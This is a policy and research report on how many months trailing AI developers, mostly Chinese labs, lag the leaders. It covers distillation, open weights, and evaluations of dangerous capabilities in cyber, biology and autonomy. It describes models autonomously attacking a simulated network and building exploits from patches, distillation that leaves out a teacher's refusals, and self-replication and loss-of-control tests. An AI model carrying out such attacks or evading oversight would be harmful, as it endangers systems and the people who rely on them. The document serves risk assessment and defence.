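| 1.6 | Gundlach, data and model size fixed | 20 | 2.0 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues (2024), pre-training only | 14 | 2.7 |
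| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 9 | 5.0 |
| 20 | Scher, forecast | 7 | 7.1 |
| 60 | Scher, weighted average | 6 | 12.2 |

Under Epoch AI's best guess, the predicted lag is about nine months and the unexplained factor shrinks from 3.7 to 2. Under Scher's forecast, almost nothing is left to explain. The higher values of *a* measure how few resources later developers needed to reproduce an old result, so they already include the benefit of distillation and copied methods. Adding a separate bonus for distillation would count its benefit twice.

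The choice of *g* matters less. If every developer's compute grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending does, the lag would shrink from nine months to seven and a half. If only the leader's compute grew fourfold and the follower's grew 2.5-fold, *k* would rise by 60% a year and the lag would slowly lengthen.

### Efficiency gains help the leaders too

Pilz and colleagues argue that cheaper training won't let trailing developers catch up with the leaders, because the leaders can use the same improvements on a larger budget. They separate two effects, adapted from Tucker and colleagues' *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance over time, so developers who were already ahead advance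 further.

In one example, a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual each have a fixed budget. As training becomes more efficient, the large investor reaches a new capability first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large investor's models can do much more.

The lag formula already accounts for this by giving the leader and the follower the same *a*. If ability rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, a higher *a* shortens the lag but leaves the score gap unchanged. Faster algorithmic progress would therefore not help a follower take the lead, but it would give everyone else less time to prepare after a leader's model first showed a dangerous ability.

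Pilz and colleagues also explain why leaders might pull further ahead than their basic model suggests. Leaders raise their spending faster than others do, design their own chips, and keep their best methods secret. OpenAI, for example, spent about $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 in 2023. But followers can close the gap on any task where performance has a ceiling. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra compute can no longer give a developer much of a lead.

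The paper's prediction that the biggest spenders reach new abilities first has mostly held up. But its main model leaves out followers learning directly from the leader's finished product, a route that has become much more important since 2023.

### What distillation copies well and badly

To distil a stronger model (the teacher), a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains its own weaker model (the student) to produce similar ones. In the original, stricter sense of distillation, the student learns the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next word. Customers of a closed model usually get only the finished text, but that is still useful for training. The teacher can also write practice problems, mark the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, or spell out the reasoning behind an answer for the student to imitate.

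Distillation is a normal technique that leading developers use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The controversy is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

The clearest measurements come from DeepSeek, which used its reasoning model R1 to train several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models in early 2025. The training set had about 800,000 examples, or roughly four billion tokens (words or pieces of words), a tiny amount compared with pre-training. Epoch AI compares the results on AIME (a mathematics competition), MATH (mostly easier mathematics problems) and GPQA (a test of graduate-level science). Size here means the number of parameters the model uses for each token.

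| Model | Size (billions) | AIME (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Distillation works best for narrow skills that a student can pick up from examples. The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but lost almost two-thirds of its score on AIME. On GPQA, it scored only a little above the 25% or so that guessing would earn. Students are also weaker at recalling facts, because a small model has less room to store them. They can look better on benchmarks than they are in practice, because the teacher's answers often cover the same kinds of problems that benchmarks test.

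Distillation saves less compute across a broad range of abilities than the MATH scores suggest. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. From this and similar cases, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

Long chains of actions are harder to learn by imitation because an agent has to recover from its own mistakes, and a student model that has seen only a teacher model's successful attempts gets little practice at this. Developers therefore still have to build practice environments and run reinforcement learning themselves, which takes compute and engineering. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, likewise says that a student's abilities depend on its developer's compute as well as on how many of the teacher's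 answers the developer can get.

A model trained on another model's answers also can't learn from answers the other model never gives. In a joint British and American government test this summer, Moonshot's Kimi K3 averaged 32% on a benchmark of writing software exploits, while the leading American models averaged 76%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have learned mainly from Claude, whose filters block requests for advanced hacking. The testers had switched off those filters, so they saw abilities that Moonshot could not have copied through the public service. This explanation is plausible but far from proven. Open models lag no further behind on cyber tasks than they usually do on other kinds of private tests, so K3's weakness may not need a special explanation.

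Safety measures don't reliably carry over to a model trained on another model's answers. A company that wants a rival's coding ability can collect the rival model's answers about code and leave out its refusals.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) alleged that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had distilled Claude by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with it. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies reached it through resellers who spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned.

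MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. All three sought Claude's reasoning or its skill at coding and using tools. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, and DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If that is right, distillation can begin almost as soon as a leader's model goes on sale.

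The volumes are large enough to matter, at least for MiniMax and Moonshot. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimates about 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI also uses. At that rate, MiniMax would have collected around 130 billion tokens and Moonshot 34 billion. DeepSeek would have collected about 1.5 billion, less than half of what it used for the Qwen students.

In July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). He also alleged that Moonshot had access to restricted Nvidia chips. On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

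China rejected the July accusation and said its AI sector had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said there was no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) defends distillation as a widely accepted technique that American companies now treat as theft and a security threat.

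Anthropic's February accusation is the strongest because it explains how the company traced the traffic, partly by matching account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't inspect those records, and Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these companies and supports export controls against China. Still, a general statement that China's progress is independent does not rebut such specific claims. The July accusation is weaker. Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3 in July, so Fable's answers could probably have influenced only the last stages of K3's training.

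Even if all the accusations are true, they show only that the companies collected the data, not how much the data improved their models. A developer can distil a rival's model and also make real advances of its own.

### Published research and staff moves

Followers also learn how the leaders' models work from papers, gossip and hiring people who built them. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. Google DeepMind announced the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 in 2020 without publishing the details. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80 on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.

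The first reasoning models spread similarly. DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1 by just over four months and, by Epoch AI's rough estimates, took about a tenth of the compute. The lag formula, with *a* at 10, would predict a delay twice as long. Reasoning was an unusually large improvement, worth about a tenfold efficiency gain on some tests, and it was fairly easy to copy once others knew it worked. Most improvements are smaller and less visible from outside.

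The leaders now publish much less. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in some detail in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expected that training methods would then spread mainly through staff moving between developers. Extending the lag formula gives an estimate of how much secrecy delays a follower. If the follower learns each of the leaders' methods three months late, and *a* is 10 and *g* is 2.5, its lag grows by about two months.

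The leaders also learn from trailing developers. They can examine DeepSeek's open models, read its papers and afford to hire the people who wrote them. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copied methods do much to offset a tenfold difference in compute. A new training run also takes perhaps three months, and the leaders keep improving their models during that time.

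If followers could copy what works, they should need fewer experiments and could spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs. Epoch AI looked for this pattern in the stock-market filings of MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax's spending fits the pattern but Z.ai's does not, so the evidence is inconclusive.

### Open weights and stolen weights

Instead of copying a model's abilities, a company can download another firm's open weights, train them further on its own data and release the result within weeks. Alibaba's Qwen models are the most popular starting point. Their share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, according to figures in Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?*. Sequoia is an investor and not a neutral observer of this market, but a change that large is unlikely to be an artefact.

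This route spreads ability very widely but does little to bring anyone closer to the frontier, because it starts from a trailing model. It does help weaker developers catch up with stronger ones. For example, the American company Thinking Machines pre-trained its Inkling model itself, then used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the next training stage. Unlike the alleged distillation of Claude, this was legal. If Moonshot did learn from Claude, some of Claude's abilities may have reached Inkling through Kimi K2.5.

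Small open models spread capability gains beyond developers to individuals. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance frontier models had reached a year earlier or less. People who run these models at home train nothing of their own, so they are not trailing developers, and an audit of developers would not reach them.

Stealing a leader's weights is the only way a follower could catch up at once. A company that did this could also distil the model without limits or account bans. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, governments and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. The thief would still need chips to run the model, and would start to fall behind again as soon as the leader trained the next one. There is no good way to estimate how often such thefts will happen. Successful ones may never come to light, so the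 lack of a known case is not very reassuring.

### Can followers keep pace with a tenth of the compute?

Epoch AI concluded in April that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't compete at the frontier. It found no reason to expect these companies to invent new methods faster than the leaders, since testing ideas also takes compute. It thought distillation would reduce their disadvantage but not eliminate it. The leaders could also keep their best models to themselves or to selected customers, which would leave less to distil.

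Moonshot's results since then are the best evidence against this view. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind at its release, a much smaller lag than the formula predicts for a company with a tenth of the compute. However, that lag was measured on public tests, and it later grew.

Followers lag further behind on private tests, by eight to ten months. This is close to the nine months that the formula gives with Epoch AI's best guess for algorithms and no separate allowance for distillation. Followers may do better on public tests both because they tune their models to the benchmarks and because they distill the skills that those tests measure. Whatever the reason, a long lag on private tests offers little reassurance about a narrow, dangerous ability, because a follower that can collect enough good examples of one skill can acquire it well before it catches up in everything else.

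## Which dangerous abilities have trailing developers reached?

Trailing developers' models can now carry out much of a cyberattack on their own, at roughly the level the leaders' models reached four to seven months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small corporate network in one of ten attempts. Trailing developers' models find software flaws almost as well as the leaders' models but are much worse at turning those flaws into working attacks. The evidence on biology and AI research is too thin to estimate the lag confidently.

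### Short tests of hacking skill

The evidence is better for cyber than for any other dangerous domain, partly because testers can attack simulated targets safely and check whether the attack worked. In its July study of open-weight models, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in programs, working out how compiled software functions, attacking websites and breaking codes. It graded the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten.

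Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. It matched them at all four difficulty levels, so easy tasks alone do not explain the result, although the sample of eight expert tasks is small. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

CAISI also rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability as equal to Opus 4.6's. By CAISI's estimates, the model is two months closer to the frontier in cyber ability than in general ability. CAISI used different tasks from AISI and ran the model on its own servers, so their agreement is good evidence for a lag of about four months on this kind of test.

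GLM-5.2 matched a February model but was still well behind the leaders in June. It solved 39% of a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a program to find a hidden piece of text. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48%, Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview 66% and GPT-5.5 just over 70%.

In other tests, the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating security incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Defenders do this work every day, but finding a vulnerability is also an early step in many attacks.

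### Attacks on a whole network

AISI also tests whether a model can carry out a long attack without help. Its main test is "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and starts with the model already inside the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

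GLM-5.2 got about as far on the network test as Opus 4.5, which was a little under seven months older. AISI's overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag combines this result with a four-month lag on short tasks, and it applies only to the best open-weight model of the time. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse on the network test than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and behind the cyber frontier even when it came out. DeepSeek's lag on this test was therefore longer than seven months.

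In 2025, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September. The new range is lower but overlaps the old one, and is based on two models. The lag has probably shrunk, but perhaps not by much.

Kimi K3 followed in July. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, so the other nine reached about step 15 on average. The two best American models finished six and seven times out of ten.

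The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. This crosses a real but fairly low danger threshold. The simulated network had no defenders or defensive software, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contained a deliberately built route to the goal. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* rightly notes that the single success does not show how reliably K3 could attack real corporate networks.

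A low success rate is less of an obstacle if each attempt is cheap. AISI estimated that a full run on the network costs about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro at list prices. A model that succeeds one time in ten needs ten attempts per success on average, which a criminal could easily afford at these prices. Against a defended network, though, failed attempts might alert the defenders.

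*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, also found that K3 had improved most at long attacks. K3 kept track of its progress across several systems and recovered from repeated setbacks. GLM-5.2 had often finished the reconnaissance or an early stage of the attack but had not solved any challenge in the same set. On a harder set, FrontierCyber, K3 made progress but had no verified solutions.

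Moonshot improved quickly. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found only a modest gain over DeepSeek's V3.1, particularly in cyber. Eight months later, K3 completed the simulated attack.

### Turning a flaw into a working exploit

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its makers did not intend. ExploitBench, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives the flawed software and the patch that fixes it, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. The score counts how many of 16 milestones the model reaches. Early milestones include running the vulnerable code and making the program crash. The most serious is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

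The Decoder reported that K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

The leaders had covered much of the 44-point score gap in a few months, so K3's lag was shorter than the year or more that the gap suggests. K3 scored below GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April, which had scored 41% and 57% in CAISI's tests two weeks earlier. Its lag on this benchmark was therefore about three months or more. It scored above GLM-5.2, whose overall cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6 from February, so the lag was probably no more than about five months. This estimate is rough, partly because scores vary between runs. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 21% in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint one.

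No such estimate is possible for arbitrary code execution, since K3 never achieved it.

### Results since July

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and at first gave access only to selected security partners. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds known vulnerabilities, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It came third on ExploitBench, behind those two models. Z.ai ran both tests itself. If it used the public versions of the American models, their safety filters may have lowered their scores by blocking some of the work.

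Independent results put GLM-5.3 further behind. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on its Cyber ECI, the cyber version of its capability index, and was at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch also had the model turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the update, which showed that it can do practical damage.

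A lag of six to seven months is longer than the four months AISI and CAISI found for GLM-5.2, but Z.ai did not necessarily fall further behind over the summer. The groups used different tests, and the leaders made an unusually large jump in April, which lengthens the lag of any trailing developer that has not yet matched it.

Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro. In late October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported a curb on cyber offence at Kimi, so the July results for K3 may poorly predict what Moonshot's newer models will do.

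### Why the longest and hardest tests show a longer lag

Small differences in reliability compound over a long attack. Suppose that all 32 steps on the simulated network are equally hard and that a model completes each one independently with probability *p*. It then finishes the whole attack with probability *p*^32. Raising *p* from about 93% to about 99% would therefore raise the chance of finishing the attack from 10% to 70%.

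This explains the large score gap on long tasks but not the longer lag. If a leading model had completed 93% of steps four months earlier, it too would have finished the attack about once in ten attempts, and the lag would be four months on both kinds of test. A longer lag on the network means followers are weaker at something short tasks do not measure.

The missing skill is probably keeping to a plan and recovering from mistakes, which a developer cannot easily copy from a stronger model's answers. GLM-5.2's attempts fit this explanation. The model reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. But AISI could not tell whether it had lost track of its plan or lacked the hacking skill for the next step.

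Part of the difference may come from how AISI measures the lag. It compares each open model with particular closed ones, and Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out almost two and a half months apart. An open model that falls just short of Opus 4.6 is therefore matched with Opus 4.5, which raises its measured lag from four months to nearly seven. AISI also treats the network result as weaker evidence because its tests include far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

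Achieving the hardest outcomes, such as arbitrary code execution, may also depend on recent breakthroughs. AISI called the April gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 some of the largest it had seen, and warned that GLM-5.2's results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. GLM-5.3's third place on ExploitBench suggests that trailing developers are making progress on exploits, but it does not show how often their models can achieve arbitrary code execution.

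### Do testers underrate open-weight models?

A model's score depends on the tools, instructions and computing budget that testers give it. Critics argue that government testers do too little elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance, with open-weight models. AISI did not tune its setup to the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

Attackers have more time than testers. They can spend months building better software around a downloaded model or training it further for hacking. The joint assessment of K3 appeared one week after the model's release, and the way the institutes had to host K3 limited which tests they could run. AISI relied on outside companies to run the open-weight models in its July study, and *How far behind are open models* warns that such hosting can lower a model's scores.

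The computing budget can matter even more. Lyptus Research measured the hacking tasks models can complete by how long they take humans, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus estimates that the length of task models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget was equivalent to about ten months of progress. That is longer than the lag between open and closed models, which Lyptus also puts at 5.7 months.

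But GPT-5.3 Codex is a leading model, so its gain does not show that testers underrate trailing models in particular. A larger budget would probably help both groups. When AISI raised the limit on its short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. Every attempt on the simulated network stopped at 100 million tokens, so a model that works slowly might have got further with a larger budget.

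Given this objection, the measured cyber lags look slightly too long, but it does not explain the results on the hardest tasks. With more tokens or better tools, K3 might have achieved code execution on a few flaws, but the effect would have to be very large for K3 to match the leaders' 20.

### Biology

The detailed biology results are mostly about leading models. One of the main tests is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent biological threats. It has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, such as why an experiment with a virus failed, and some include images. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

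SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It scored 52.0% on one test, more than any of the experts who had taken it, and 53.2% on 96 questions about knowledge that only a handful of world-class biologists have. On a separate test of computer-based laboratory tasks, it beat the median expert but not other leading models. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI also supplied a version of that model without the usual refusals, which gives a better picture of its full ability.

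There is much less evidence about trailing developers. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than American models did. But CAISI did not grade whether the answers were correct, and a detailed wrong answer could even set back someone trying to make a weapon.

General science tests give indirect evidence. On GPQA, which covers biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, against 92.9% for Mythos Preview and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. On FrontierScience, which uses harder olympiad problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, while the leading models scored between 79% and 83%. GLM-5.2 clearly knows a lot of science, but neither test covers the practical details that make laboratory work with viruses difficult.

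Two other sources come close to filling the gap. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models about four months ahead of open-weight ones, but this is the same as Epoch AI's figure for general ability and may not be a measurement of biology at all. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested K3's knowledge of subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses and compared it with that of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of those three models was at the frontier by then, so the audit cannot show how far K3 is behind the leaders.

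SecureBio's public dashboard could be used to estimate how far trailing developers lag in biology. It covers models from nine companies and includes a Bio Capabilities Index built like the ECI. Concordia AI, which studies AI safety in China, also tracks biological risk. Its platform covered 15 developers when it started in 2025, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. In August 2026, Concordia reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

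Without a direct measurement, the general lag is the best guide. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, whose data run to October 2025, found that leading models had overtaken PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Even the longest estimate of the general lag, ten months, would put the best trailing models at that level by August 2026, so they have probably passed the experts on written tests. Written tests cannot establish whether these models could help a novice produce a dangerous virus.

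### Autonomy and AI research

Loss of control becomes a more serious concern as models get better at working unsupervised for long periods. Mozilla estimates from time horizons that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind. GLM-5.2's poor result on PortBench, CAISI's private software test, suggests a longer lag. But the leaders also differ widely on that test, where Opus 4.8 scored 61% and Mythos Preview about 80%.

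A model that can do AI research could speed up the development of its successors. PostTrainBench tests one part of this ability, in which an agent must improve a small language model by training it further. GLM-5.2, from the trailing developer Z.ai, had the best score of any model, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But GLM-5.2's weak result on PortBench makes it unlikely that Z.ai was ahead in research ability more broadly.

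There is no comparable figure for self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running. AISI tested the five best frontier models in the third quarter of 2025 on the skills this would require. The models were good at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access. AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate itself in practice or would try to.

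Evidence is also missing for entire companies. The government tests of trailing models described above cover only Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, so they don't show how far SpaceXAI, Meta, Amazon or Mistral lag in cyber or biology. These companies' general scores are a poor substitute, because a developer can be much stronger or weaker in one dangerous field than it is overall.

### The lag in each domain

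The table gives the best measured match in each domain. Kimi K3 has since gone further than GLM-5.2 on the simulated network, but the joint assessment did not match it with an older leading model. The range for exploits is the rough estimate from K3's ExploitBench score.

| Domain | Source | Best trailing model | Equivalent leading model | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, short tasks | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
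| Cyber, simulated network | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| Cyber, writing exploits | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 | 3 to 5 |
| Cyber, combined index | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 |
| Biology | – | No direct comparison | – | Unknown |
| Autonomy, time horizon | Mozilla | Open-weight models as a group | – | 4.4 |
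| Autonomy, software | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Below Claude Opus 4.6 | More than 4 |
| AI research, one test | *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* | GLM-5.2 | None ahead | 0 |
| Self-replication | AISI | No trailing model tested | – | Unknown |

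## Is a model still dangerous once better ones exist?

Only some of a model's dangers fade as better models appear. A year-old model that can help someone make a biological weapon is about as dangerous as a new one, unless society has improved its defences in the meantime. A model's hacking ability becomes less dangerous once stronger models have helped fix the flaws an attacker would use and the fixes have reached users, but attackers are sometimes faster. Trailing the leading developers most reduces the risk of losing control of very capable systems and the risk from AI that speeds up AI research, because both arise first at the leading developers.

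### Absolute, relative and frontier-first risks

A risk is absolute if it depends on what a model can do, regardless of what other models can do. Someone who wants to make a known virus needs a certain amount of help, and a model that can give that help stays just as useful when a better one exists. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls such abilities fixed-capability targets and contrasts them with frontier targets, which concern whichever model is best at the time. A policy aimed at a fixed ability has to cover more developers every year because the ability keeps getting cheaper to develop, while a policy aimed at the frontier can concentrate on a few enormous computing clusters.

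A model's absolute risk can therefore grow even after better ones exist. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that models cheap enough to run on local hardware have ended any hope of detecting their misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A terrorist might get more use from a trailing model that runs locally than from a leading one that its developer monitors.

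A risk is relative if it depends on the balance between attackers and defenders. Cyberattack is the main example. A leading model may find a software flaw months before a trailing model can exploit it, and one fix can protect every user. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped to design. A new vaccine also has to go through trials and manufacturing, however quickly a model designs it.

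Some risks are frontier-first, meaning they appear first in the most capable systems. Active loss of control is one, since a system must be very capable to resist competent oversight. AI that speeds up AI research is another, since the leading developers' models are usually the first good enough to do this work.

These categories overlap. Toner treats hacking of critical infrastructure as a fixed-capability problem, which is right for a power station that cannot update its software for a year, because a fix doesn't help the operator until it is installed.

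### Why trailing developers might matter less

Pilz and colleagues argue that the biggest spenders reach new abilities first. If they are right, those developers will usually encounter new dangers first too, and watching them closely gives early warning about other developers.

Pilz and colleagues allow for two exceptions. First, some dangerous tools are specialised and take little compute to train, so a small developer could build one before the leaders do. The protein-folding system AlphaFold took about 10^20 operations, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in the same year, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. Second, a leader can miss a dangerous ability in its own model, so that outsiders discover it only after a wide release and any warning comes late or not at all.

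A warning is useful only if people act on it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops an ability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Most AI policy acts on the first two stages, while adaptation acts on the last three through avoidance, defence and remedy. For a cyberattack on a power grid, avoidance could mean countries agreeing to catch and prosecute attackers, defence could mean using AI to find and fix flaws, and remedy could mean backup power for hospitals and rehearsals for restarting the grid.

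These measures work no matter whose model the attacker uses. They become more attractive as the number of developers grows, because regulators find it harder to control what each one builds and releases. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3.

Toner applies the same idea to the lag, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", the time when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Her suggestions include training the people who run infrastructure, building the best models' abilities into defensive software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment, though she says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

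Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a dangerous ability, as can forecasters by spotting it before any model has it. If forecasters saw an ability coming three months before a leader reached it, a six-month lag would give defenders nine months to prepare.

Toner prefers this to trying to hold back dangerous models indefinitely. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that nuclear nonproliferation has required an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Enforcement was possible only because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, a scarce physical material. Toner compares AI to an imagined world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion for the traces in the soil.

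The case for relying on the lag holds only if defenders can finish their work in a few months. Bernardi and colleagues name three obstacles: people may not know about the danger, institutions may lack money or skill, and countries may fail to coordinate. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely known. Toner also warns that the lag may be too short, for instance if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

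The buffer may have almost run out in biology, where defenses such as vaccine factories and disease monitoring take years to build. Toner thought the buffer for help with known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI reported, in early 2025, that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help. The best trailing models have probably reached that level by now. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

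### What defenders have to finish within the lag

Cybersecurity gives the best test of the argument, because this year defenders had a clear warning and a head start. In April, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations instead of the public, through Project Glasswing. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Five months later, the same report described Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as another model with a strong ability to build complete exploits on its own. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI independently found a similar lag of six to seven months.

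To benefit from the head start, defenders have to find a flaw, write a fix, distribute it and get users to install it. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than installing fixes. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that most cyberattacks use known flaws that companies have not yet patched. Companies often need to test that a patch will not crash their systems before they install it, and many patches require shutting a system down temporarily.

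Attackers can move much faster than this. Anthropic had Mythos Preview study 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working exploits for eight. From 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, it built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The slowest of these took 5.7 hours, according to Axios. Attacks on real systems can be nearly as quick. Digital Today, citing Google's *M-Trends 2026*, reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in the software Marimo after less than 10 hours. A company that takes six months to install an update is therefore still exposed when a five-month head start ends.

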